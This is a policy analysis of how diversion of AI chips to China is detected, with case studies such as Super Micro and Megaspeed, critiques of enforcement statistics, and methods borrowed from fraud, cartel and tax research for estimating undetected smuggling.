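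IAPS's *Issue Brief* supporting the bill acknowledges that BIS may need a foreign government's help to collect a fine, and that small resellers may be unable to pay one that matches the size of the diversion. But it says that the major server makers and distributors are usually headquartered in the United States, and that many foreign companies have assets or business there.

That reply is convincing for schemes that depend on someone at a large manufacturer. It is less convincing for resale after delivery, where the manufacturer's staff may be unaware of the diversion and those who know about it work for companies that BIS can't easily fine. A fixed minimum award would help in those cases, but neither version of the bill includes one.

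### How many cases begin with a tip?

Nobody appears to have published a study that sorts a large sample of export cases by how they began. Court papers often leave out how an investigation started, and agencies have good reason to protect their sources. Bauer and Bromley examined seven European cases in detail, including machine tools sent from Spain to Iran and chemicals sent from Belgium to Syria. Seven cases are too few to estimate what share of investigations begin with a tip. A larger European sample would be hard to assemble because several EU countries have little or no experience prosecuting these offenses.

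Research on corporate fraud offers a rough comparison. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds not exposed by the company's own management, employees exposed about 17 percent, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, 7 percent.

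The same study gives the best evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are especially relevant to healthcare, because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in industries where such rewards were rarely available. Healthcare differs in other ways too, and the sample was small, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Among employees who were publicly named as having exposed fraud, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly as a result.

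The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about cases they have investigated, most of them involving people who stole from or cheated their employers. Its 2024 survey covered 1,921 cases. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, about three times as many as internal audits did. Employees sent 52 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and suppliers 11 percent. Employee tips therefore exposed roughly 22 percent of all cases, and tips from customers and suppliers about 14 percent.

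Both studies include only frauds that somebody discovered. If authorities detected 10 of 100 diversions, four of them through tips, tips would account for 40 percent of detected cases but would have exposed only 4 percent of all diversions.

### Does the comparison hold for smuggling?

Tips from inside a smuggling company are probably rarer than the fraud survey suggests. In most cases fraud examiners see, the employer is the victim, so its managers want to hear about the crime and often run a hotline. A smuggling company profits from the crime, which its managers may be running. Its customers are also unlikely to complain, because they want the goods.

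The number of people who know about the scheme also matters. Suppose each of them independently has a chance q of reporting it. The formula for random end-use checks then also gives the chance that at least one of n people reports it:

1 − (1 − q)^n

| People who know | If each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% |
| 200 | 87% | 98% |

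A front company with five trusted employees is much less exposed to tips than a scheme that 50 people know about, and it stays fairly safe even if rewards double its employees' willingness to talk. In this example, doubling q raises the chance of a tip by only 5 percentage points for the front company, compared with 25 for the larger scheme.

The table probably overstates the danger to a large scheme, because a smuggler chooses loyal people and tells the rest as little as possible. Hundreds of people may handle a shipment of servers without knowing that the end user is false. Those who do know may talk to one another, so their decisions about reporting are not independent, and each may wait for someone else to report first.

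A smuggler who wants thousands of the newest chips usually needs help from people outside the front company. Someone at the manufacturer has to approve the order, allocate scarce stock and answer questions about the customer. If those employees know or suspect the truth, a large scheme is more likely to produce a tip than a small one. Tips could then reveal a larger share of diverted goods than of diverted shipments. Buying on the open resale market avoids this risk, because a buyer can collect the same number of chips from many small resellers who know nothing about one another.

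### Would rewards attract too many weak tips?

BIS already has more leads than it can follow quickly, and rewards could bring in thousands of guesses from people hoping for money. The SEC's program, the model for the BIS bill, gives some support to this worry. The SEC received about 18,000 tips in fiscal 2023 and paid awards to 68 people, though mostly for tips from earlier years, so these figures don't give a success rate. In fiscal 2024, two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips.

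The SEC has kept its whistleblower program working by making people swear that their information is true and banning those who abuse the program. It has helped to produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, according to IAPS. The U.S. Senate version of the BIS bill would similarly allow awards only for information given under penalty of perjury, and would let BIS refuse reports from people who had repeatedly sent ones that were not credible.

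Whether BIS could handle the tips depends on how many arrive and how long each takes to review. If it received 2,000 a year and spent ten hours on each, it would need about 11 full-time employees, or 4 to 5 percent of its enforcement positions in fiscal 2024, which seems manageable. The formal investigations would be harder to staff, since the bill would require one for every credible report and export cases often take years. The bill would let BIS use money from fines to pay for this work, but the first fines might not arrive for a year or two.

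In fiscal 2021, three quarters of SEC whistleblowers had tried to report the problem inside their company first, IAPS notes. This suggests that most employees would not do what some companies fear, which is skip internal hotlines and go straight to the government for a reward.

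## How did the known AI chip cases come to light?

Seven AI chip cases are public in enough detail to compare. US prosecutors have brought charges in five, and Singapore's prosecutors in one. The seventh, Megaspeed, is under criminal investigation, and the company denies wrongdoing. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Case | Quantity | Charged | Outcome | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | $390 million of servers, roughly 15,600 H100s | February 2025 | — | Anonymous tip |
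| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | August 2025 | — | — |
| Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper) | 1,776 H100s | By October 2025 | Owner and company pleaded guilty | — |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | November 2025 | — | — |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers sold, at least $510 million of them traced to China | March 2026 | Two arrests, one fugitive | Not disclosed when charged |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Millions of dollars of chips sought | March 2026 | — | — |
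| Megaspeed | About 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for | No charge | Investigation open | Government monitoring |

Most of the chip counts come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compiles indictments and news reports. Some are less precise than they look. The two entries for the Singapore case both work out at exactly $25,000 a chip, so Epoch AI probably estimated the number of chips from the servers' value.

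The list is also incomplete. In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The five US cases in the table account for 15 people and one company, so the list is missing at least one defendant and probably a whole investigation.

### Super Micro

The defendants in the largest case are two insiders at the server maker Super Micro and an outside broker. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang Chang managed its Taiwan office. Prosecutors call the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, a "fixer". The following account comes from prosecutors, who have yet to prove it.

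Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers and pose as the end user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own site in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for the trip to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

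The well-known figure of $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025, not all of which necessarily reached China. Prosecutors allege that most did, but they give a value only for late April to mid-May 2025. In those three weeks or so, they say, the defendants diverted at least $510 million of servers, a fifth of the two-year total. The Trump administration had just halted sales of the H20, so Chinese demand for smuggled chips was probably rising. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty by assuming that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the servers were diverted.

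Super Micro's compliance team had doubts about Company-1 and, as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for the servers it was buying. The compliance team had strong evidence of a problem, since the customer was buying more servers than it could house, but the people it had to convince included a co-founder of Super Micro.

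In August 2025 Super Micro audited Company-1's stock. The defendants had set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas, where the real ones were supposed to be. Scannell reports for CNN, in *Co-founder of tech company charged*, that some conspirators entertained an auditor away from the site while others photographed the dummies.

The Commerce Department then arranged its own post-shipment verification for December 2025. Before the inspectors came, Sun and another broker took some of the same dummies out of their boxes. They used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and the boxes, then repacked everything in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this.

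An inspector who compared the stickers with the invoice might have found nothing wrong. The surest way to expose the swap was to open a box and switch the server on, which takes much longer than reading a label and requires power, cooling and someone who knows the machine. An inspector could test only a sample of the thousands of servers in a warehouse, but even a small sample would have been enough here, because a dummy that fails to start is hard to explain.

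Prosecutors did not explain in their announcement what the Commerce inspectors concluded, when investigators obtained the footage, or what first made anyone in government suspect Company-1. Epoch AI mentions a hold that BIS placed on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment, but gives no date. The other summary mentions only the holds by Super Micro's staff. If BIS did act first, the December visit tested an existing suspicion and was not how officials discovered the scheme.

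Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California in March 2026, while Chang remained at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. It says the three men deceived it, and it has cut ties with them.

### Four smaller American cases

ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, opened shortly after the first chip controls took effect. Its operators allegedly exported chips to China without a license from October 2022 to July 2025, according to the Department of Justice. Investigators reviewed export and business records and found at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of those companies had paid ALX, which instead received money from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024, as Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reports.

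Customs could see shipments going to Singapore, and a bank could see money coming from China. Neither fact is suspicious alone, but someone who compared the trade and payment records could have found the scheme much earlier, since the $1 million payment came 19 months before the charges.

In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that, according to the plea agreement, apparently reached China, so the dollar value of a smuggling case can be a poor guide to how many goods got through.

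Federal authorities detained some of the Gatekeeper equipment before it could leave. A second defendant, Benlin Yuan, then allegedly directed discussions about a story that would persuade them to release it, including false information about the final customer. The detention thus prompted conversations that prosecutors could use as evidence of intent, which is often the hardest part of an export case to prove.

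In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with smuggling chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The case is named after Janford Realtor, a Florida company that sold no real estate. Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 carried 400 A100s, and law enforcement stopped two more that would have contained newer H100s and H200s. Epoch AI estimates that the 400 A100s have the computing capacity of 126 H100s. That is less than a twelfth of the capacity in the ALX case, although Janford involved about a quarter as many chips.

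Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026), a notice from a Maryland state intelligence center. Since the charge is conspiracy, it does not by itself show that any chips left the country.

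### Singapore and the sellers whom reporters found

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about who would use the servers. The charge does not depend on whether the sale broke American export rules. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the investigation followed an anonymous tip and that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. He did not know whether they had gone further, so it is unclear whether the case involves diversion to China.

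Reporters have found other sellers, and Epoch AI lists five of them. They range from a college student with six A100s to a broker called Mike with about 4,800 chips. Another broker, who calls himself William, arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff. The visit could have exposed the sale, but its purpose was to make sure the equipment was installed properly.

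The five sellers handled about 9,300 chips between them. Reporters could find them because they advertise, and because selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China. A front company with a single large customer has no need to advertise, so reporters are less likely to find it.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. It was once the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese video game developer. *What we know about the mystery woman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in March 2023 the company took its present name and Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, became its managing director and owner.

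According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion from 2023 to November 2025, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000 GPUs, which is about 50,000 (37 percent) fewer than Megaspeed had imported.

The missing GPUs may not have been diverted. Some may have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Others may have arrived after Nvidia counted, or Megaspeed may have sold them lawfully. To settle the question, an investigator would need the serial number of every imported server and a record of where each one went. Epoch AI estimates the missing computing power at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most of the missing chips seem to be from the powerful Blackwell generation, but its model includes the possibility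 that none were diverted.

The Justice and Commerce Departments published a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, after its monitoring of possible chip diversion found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the investigation.

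Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that describes a less orderly handover. According to the Times, work at Commerce stopped suddenly in late 2025, after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators to ask about the case. Teter wrote that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Some agents thought this might taint the investigation, and people familiar with the matter told the Times that the transfer was meant to protect it. The departments said their timeline would correct inaccurate reporting, but they did not mention the email. In both accounts, officials suspected Megaspeed long before the public heard much about it.

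### The Nvidia affair of autumn 2026

The case became a national scandal because of Alice Huang's relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. They are not related. The New York Times reported in late October 2026 that US authorities believed she was a Chinese spy, and he acknowledged an affair with her in a letter to employees about a week later. He resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, under pressure from President Trump and with AI shares falling, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

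The scandal raises separate questions that need different evidence. One is whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. The Straits Times' *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026) reports that American officials believe she stayed in contact with China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 to autumn 2026. Beijing calls the allegations baseless, and Nvidia's board has said it has no reason to believe that she obtained trade secrets. Another question is whether Nvidia's access to senior officials affected the Megaspeed investigation or the rules on chip sales. Jensen Huang confirmed to senators that Nvidia gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project, a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

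The remaining question is whether chips went from Megaspeed to China, and it is the only one that bears directly on detection. Reporters have found more evidence since the scandal broke. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes a data center in China with a GB300 NVL72, which is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and one of Nvidia's most powerful products. Five days later, the New York Times traced nearly 400 servers with Nvidia chips to three Chinese companies tied to Alice Huang and her family.

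Reporters made the second discovery with a new method, tracing servers through loan filings. Chinese companies can pledge servers as collateral for a loan, and the lender registers the pledge with China's central bank. The filings did not mention Nvidia, but they listed serial numbers, which reporters looked up on the websites of the two manufacturers, Super Micro and Gigabyte, to see which chips each server contained. Most had H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Many of the filings date from before December 2025, when the H200 was still banned.

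Records of loan collateral are more reliable than a customs form that a smuggler fills in, because a borrower has a reason to describe its collateral accurately. But they cover only servers that someone has borrowed against.

The discovery is strong evidence that restricted servers reached companies close to Alice Huang, but it accounts for few of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs. If each of the 400 servers held eight GPUs, they contained about 3,200, or 6 percent of the missing total. The servers may not have come from Megaspeed. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed's reported suppliers were Nvidia and Aivres, while Super Micro and Gigabyte made these servers. Super Micro has said it does no business with the Chinese companies involved, and Gigabyte is looking into the matter.

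Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left in 2025 and that outside lawyers are leading an internal investigation, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). Scribner writes that she had already resigned soon after another company bought Megaspeed in November 2023, but employees told The Wall Street Journal that she continued to run it. Her formal title evidently didn't reflect who was in charge, which is a problem for any export rule that relies on naming a company's owners and managers.

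### What Huang told the Senate

Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, two days after House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. He now acknowledged the smuggling and blamed it on a complicated supply chain, in which computer makers build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell those to data centers and cloud companies. When Senator Andy Kim asked about businesses that rent computing power from those companies, Huang replied that they were "not my customers", Mollman and Feldman report.

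Huang also said that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed when, during a site visit, the company refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Teter then put Megaspeed on the no-ship list. According to the official timeline, Commerce had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records a month before that, so Nvidia may have acted because of the refusal, the government's interest, or both.

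Huang told senators that he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips, but in his written statement he said that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Both can be true if he heard the suspicion and dismissed it, or if the written statement refers to an earlier period. He also maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That leaves open whether customers Nvidia did not suspect diverted chips, and it could be true even if Nvidia asked few questions.

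Senator Katie Britt pressed Huang on companies affiliated with restricted customers. He said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports. Reporters found affiliates that Nvidia had missed, even though Nvidia had sales records, staff on site and a direct relationship with the buyer.

A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

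### How long did detection take?

Court papers rarely show when officials first learned of a scheme, so the detection lags here end at the earliest official act with a public date. These lags are upper limits, because officials may have known much earlier.

| Case | First shipment | Earliest dated official act | Detection lag, at most | First shipment to charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | Charge, August 2025 | 34 months | 34 months |
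| Singapore | 2023 | Charge, February 2025 | 25 months | 14–25 months |
| Super Micro | 2024 | End-use check, December 2025 | 23 months | 15–26 months |
| Hao Global | October 2024 | Guilty plea, October 2025 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 | Charge, November 2025 | 13 months | 13 months |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | — | Charge, March 2026 | — | — |
| Megaspeed | 2023 (first imports) | Investigation opened, 2024 | 21 months | No charge yet |

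The ranges are there because some dates are known only to the year. For Singapore, 2023 is the year of the earliest alleged fraud. For Super Micro, 2024 is the year Company-1 started buying, and the first diversion may have come later. If the first diversion came in late April 2025, the earliest period for which prosecutors give a value, the end-use check followed within eight months. For Megaspeed, the 21-month figure is based on the assumption that imports began in March 2023 and that Commerce opened its investigation at the very end of 2024.

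In the five cases with dates for both the first shipment and the charge, the median time between them is between 14 and 25 months. Detection took less time than that, because investigators need time to build a case before charging anyone. Hsu's scheme, for example, ended in May 2025, five months before his plea. If it ended because officials stepped in, they detected it within about seven months.

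These cases are probably quicker than average, though, because the slowest ones have not surfaced yet. BIS cases usually take four to five years to investigate and close, and the chip controls reached their fourth anniversary only in October 2026.

Suppose, for example, that ten smuggling schemes start each January from 2023 to 2026, and that prosecutors charge two of each year's ten after one year, two more after two years, and so on until they have charged all ten after five years. The average delay is three years. By the end of 2026, prosecutors have charged eight of the schemes from 2023, six from 2024, four from 2025 and two from 2026. These 20 charged schemes have an average delay of two years. An analyst who looked only at them would underestimate the delay by a third and miss half of the 40 schemes.

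Even a short lag in detection can be too long. Super Micro servers worth $510 million went to China in three weeks, so detecting the diversion after two months would have been too late to stop it.

### Which methods found the cases?

The first lead is known in only two of the seven cases. The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip, and the Megaspeed case began with monitoring by the Commerce Department. Commerce has not explained what that monitoring involved. It could have been customs data, intelligence, bank reports or a mixture. Two cases are far too few to rank the methods by how often they start a case.

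More is known about the methods that supplied evidence later.

| Method | Cases in which it is known to have played a part |
|---|---|
| End-use check | Super Micro, Megaspeed |
| Seller's own audit or site visit | Super Micro, Megaspeed |
| Shipping, payment or business records | ALX Solutions, Megaspeed |
| Detained or intercepted cargo | Hao Global, Janford Realtor |
| Tip | Singapore |
| Reporters' research | Megaspeed |

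Both end-use checks took place after officials or the seller had doubts about the buyer, which fits the low number of checks BIS makes. The checks were still useful, because the Super Micro defendants had to stage a deception to get through one, and prosecutors now have the footage.

No public case is known to have started with a hidden tracker. This is weak evidence that trackers do not work, because court papers often leave out the first lead.

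The count also changes when the cases are weighted by size. By Epoch AI's figures, the cases in the table, excluding Zheng, Kelly and English, add up to about 271,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 52 percent of that and Megaspeed for 41 percent, and these are the two least certain quantities. If only half of the Super Micro servers and none of Megaspeed's were diverted, the total would be about 90,000. The same court papers and news reports therefore support totals that differ by a factor of three, and neither total includes undetected smuggling.

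### Why case totals mislead

Government totals of convictions and indictments cover far more than dual-use smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists 65 convictions for fiscal 2025. Of the first ten listed, two are drug cases, two are gun cases, one concerns stolen vehicles, and none is about AI chips.

One of the drug cases involved drones sent to Mexico to help with narcotics smuggling. The other was a cocaine and money laundering conspiracy that used exported aircraft. The defendant in that case received 192 months in prison, which is 7 percent of all the prison time BIS reports for the year. Both cases involved exports, so BIS had a reason to investigate them, but an analyst who used total prison time to measure enforcement against dual-use smuggling would count a cocaine case as one of the biggest successes.

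The total of 162 indictments for calendar 2025 has the same problem. The Justice Department charged its 17 semiconductor defendants over almost two years. Even if it had charged them all in 2025, and BIS had counted each defendant separately, they would make up only about a tenth of that year's indictments. A slight fall in gun cases could offset a doubling of AI chip cases, leaving the total unchanged.

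Penalty totals can also be a misleading measure of enforcement. The Justice and Commerce Departments cited an eighteen-fold rise in penalties as proof of stronger enforcement. BIS's civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but $95 million of the 2025 total came from a settlement with Cadence, the chip-design software company. Without that settlement, civil penalties would have risen to about $13 million. Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose even faster, from $6 million to $216 million, but a few large cases can dominate those totals as well.

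The year of a charge is also weak evidence of when the crime occurred. The ALX charges added to the 2025 total, but the alleged exports began in 2022. If agents had discovered the company two years earlier, the 2025 total would have been lower even though enforcement would have been better.

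## How can anyone estimate what was never caught?

Calculating a detection rate requires the total number of smuggling schemes, but court files and news reports cover only the known ones. Researchers who study fraud, price fixing, tax evasion and drugs have the same problem and have found several ways to estimate the total. Each method replaces the missing count with an assumption, so how well it works for export diversion depends largely on whether that assumption would hold there.

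### Why caught cases are a poor sample

The schemes that authorities catch can be a misleading sample of all schemes, because careless smugglers are easier to catch. Suppose smugglers run 100 careless schemes and 100 careful ones, and authorities catch half of the careless schemes and 5 percent of the careful ones, or 55 in all. Careless schemes make up 91 percent of those caught, so an analyst who assumed the rest were similar would conclude that most schemes are careless, when only half are. If each careless scheme moves 100 chips and each careful one moves 1,000, authorities have caught 27.5 percent of the schemes but only 9 percent of the chips.

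The same bias can distort estimates of how long schemes last. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration*, examined this for cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree not to compete, often by fixing prices. Cartels that are easy to discover are overrepresented among the known ones, and because discovery cuts their lives short, they make the average cartel look shorter-lived than it is. Cartels that tend to fall apart quickly have the opposite effect, because many disappear before anyone notices them. In most of Harrington and Wei's simulations the net error was below 20 percent, but it reached about 34 percent when cartels collapsed often and some were much more prone to collapse than others.

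Smuggling probably involves both effects. A front company that makes one shipment and closes is easy to miss, and so is a careful one that runs for years.

### Breaking the rules on purpose

Investigators who run a covert test know the total number of violations in it because they commit them all. If they send 100 forbidden packages and customs stops 10, the detection rate for packages like those is 10 percent.

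Undercover GAO investigators ran such a test between May 2008 and June 2009. They invented a company, gave it a website and rented mailboxes for its deliveries, as Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Military And Dual-Use Technology*. The test covered seven dual-use goods and five military ones, and the investigators bought ten of the 12 for about $14,300 in total. They got two encrypted military radios on loan. They did not buy an oscilloscope that cost more than $7,500, but they confirmed that the distributor would have sold it to them.

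The purchases included a $735 triggered spark gap, a high-voltage switch with medical uses that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. The sale was legal because American companies could sell such goods domestically without checking the buyer's identity, unless they had reason to know the buyer meant to export them. Some sellers asked for a signed statement about the end use, and the investigators filled it in falsely. One seller searched public records for the fictitious buyer and noticed nothing wrong.

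The investigators then got non-working versions of some items from the manufacturers and mailed them in plain boxes to a country known for transshipment. The boxes passed through US customs without inspection, and foreign police who knew about the test sent them back unopened. US officials were not surprised, and told GAO that they could not search every package leaving the country.

Kutz identifies two of the exported items, a gyro chip that can steer missiles and an accelerometer, but does not give the number of packages, so nobody can calculate a useful detection rate. If GAO sent two packages and both got through, the formula for random end-use checks would give an upper limit of 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence, on the share of such packages that customs stops. To bring that limit below 5 percent, GAO would have needed to get 59 packages through in a row.

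A covert test also measures only the controls the testers go through. GAO's investigators had no foreign customer wiring them money and no warehouse staff who might talk, and they did not use the same route for years. Real smugglers leave more traces, so their overall chance of detection is higher than their chance of being stopped at the border. A single chip in a plain box is also easier to get past customs than a pallet of servers.

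### What happened to Arthur Andersen's clients

Sometimes an outside event exposes one group of companies to much closer scrutiny than another. If the two groups were equally dishonest beforehand, the difference in detected misconduct shows how much investigators normally miss.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen as such an event. The firm audited about a fifth of large American public companies before it collapsed in 2002 because of an accounting scandal at one of its clients, the energy company Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also looked for similar frauds.

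Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, which the researchers assume was the same in both groups. Let p be the normal chance that a fraud comes to light, and let a be the chance for a former Andersen client. The share of companies with an exposed fraud is then p × f among the others and a × f among Andersen's clients. Dividing the first by the second removes the unknown f:

(p × f) / (a × f) = p / a

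If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, a equals 1 and the ratio is the normal detection rate.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. For frauds that auditors exposed, the ratio was 0.29, based on only 21 cases. The published figures imply that seven of these were at former Andersen clients and 14 at other companies. If two of the seven had been at other companies, the ratio would have been 0.47. A second measure counted corrections to published accounts, excluding those that fixed only clerical errors. It had 168 cases and gave a similar ratio of 0.34.

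By combining the two measures, the researchers arrived at a best estimate that about 33 percent of fraud is detected, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. Two broader measures, based on shareholder lawsuits and SEC enforcement, gave 47 and 52 percent. "Fraud" is a loose term here, because the lawsuits ended in settlements and some of the accounting corrections may have been honest mistakes.

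The assumption that both groups were equally dishonest holds up fairly well. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or fraud risk. The gap also largely disappeared in 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded. If Andersen had attracted more dishonest clients, some of the gap should have remained.

The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is much less plausible. If scrutiny exposed only 80 percent, the normal detection rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or 26 percent. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit.

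A similar study of smuggling would need an event that exposed a fairly ordinary group of buyers. For example, if police seized the records of a large freight company in Singapore, investigators could check all its customers and compare the diversion they found with what was already known about the customers of other freight companies. But smugglers may have chosen that company because it asked few questions. Its customers would then include more smugglers than average, and the comparison would make normal enforcement look weaker than it is.

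### How long cartels last

In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) used time instead of a comparison group. They estimated from 184 convictions between 1961 and 1988 that US authorities had at most a 13 to 17 percent chance of indicting a price-fixing conspiracy in any given year.

If the same share of cartels ends every year, the average life of a cartel is 1 divided by that share. For example, an average life of six years and eight months means that 15 percent end each year. The researchers could therefore estimate the yearly rate at which cartels end from how long known cartels lasted.

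But cartels also end without anyone discovering them, because members cheat each other or the market changes. Harrington and Wei point out that the lives of known cartels cannot separate discovery from collapse. Let q be the yearly chance of discovery and k the yearly chance of collapse. If 85 percent of cartels survive each year, then

(1 − k) × (1 − q) = 0.85

Many pairs of k and q satisfy this equation. If a cartel is as likely to be discovered in the year it collapses as in any earlier year, and can't be discovered later, the share of cartels that authorities ever discover is q / 0.15.

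| Yearly chance of discovery (q) | Yearly chance of collapse (k) | Share ever discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 67% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 7% |

Known cartels would have the same average life in all four rows. Bryant and Eckard's figure is therefore a ceiling on the yearly chance of getting caught, and it doesn't measure how many cartels are never caught. Economists have often missed this distinction. One article cited the estimate as evidence that authorities detect only 13 to 17 percent of American cartels, and a brief to a US appeals court used it to support a claim that more than two thirds of cartel activity goes undetected. Harrington admits that he also misread the figure in earlier work.

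Even a true yearly rate differs from the detection rate used here, because the chance of discovery accumulates over time. A cartel that runs for five years with a 15 percent chance of discovery each year has a 56 percent chance of discovery overall.

Later studies used the same approach and got about 13 percent a year for the European Union and 24 percent for a group of developing countries. They have the same limitation, which would be worse for smuggling because a scheme can end as soon as the buyer has enough chips or a change in the rules makes the purchase legal.

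### Random tax audits

BIS could estimate undetected diversion by doing end-use checks at random, much as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates unpaid tax. The IRS audits a random sample of tax returns, measures how much tax people failed to report, and scales the result up to the whole country. For the tax years 2014 to 2016, it estimated that Americans paid about 85 percent of their taxes on time and without enforcement, leaving a shortfall of $496 billion a year.

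Auditors miss some unreported income too, so the IRS compares auditors of different skill and experience to adjust for what they missed. If the best auditors regularly find twice as much unreported income as the average auditor in similar returns, the average auditor is probably missing at least half of it.

The adjustment raised the estimate of tax that individuals underreported from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). By that estimate, the examiners had found about 52 percent of the missing money, even though they could demand records and question the taxpayer. The IRS published no margin of error, and GAO criticized it for not studying why its examiners missed so much. In July 2025 the IRS told GAO that it was working with outside experts on a new method.

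Export control officers have less power than tax examiners, so there is little reason to expect them to be better at detecting violations. If they recognized only 52 percent of the diverted shipments they visited, 174 random checks that found nothing would rule out only diversion rates above 3.3 percent, rather than above 1.7 percent with perfect inspectors.

Taxpayers also report income more accurately when someone else reports it to the IRS. They declare wages, which employers report, with 99 percent accuracy. The misreporting rate is about 55 percent for income with little or no outside reporting, such as some farm and rental income, Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. A Malaysian company's resale of a server for cash is more like rental income, because nobody else has to report the sale.

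The IRS estimate excludes tax on income from illegal activities. It may also be too low for offshore accounts and complex partnerships, where even good examiners struggle. Random audits therefore work least well against the people who hide money most carefully, and smugglers are more like them than like a taxpayer who forgets to report some income.

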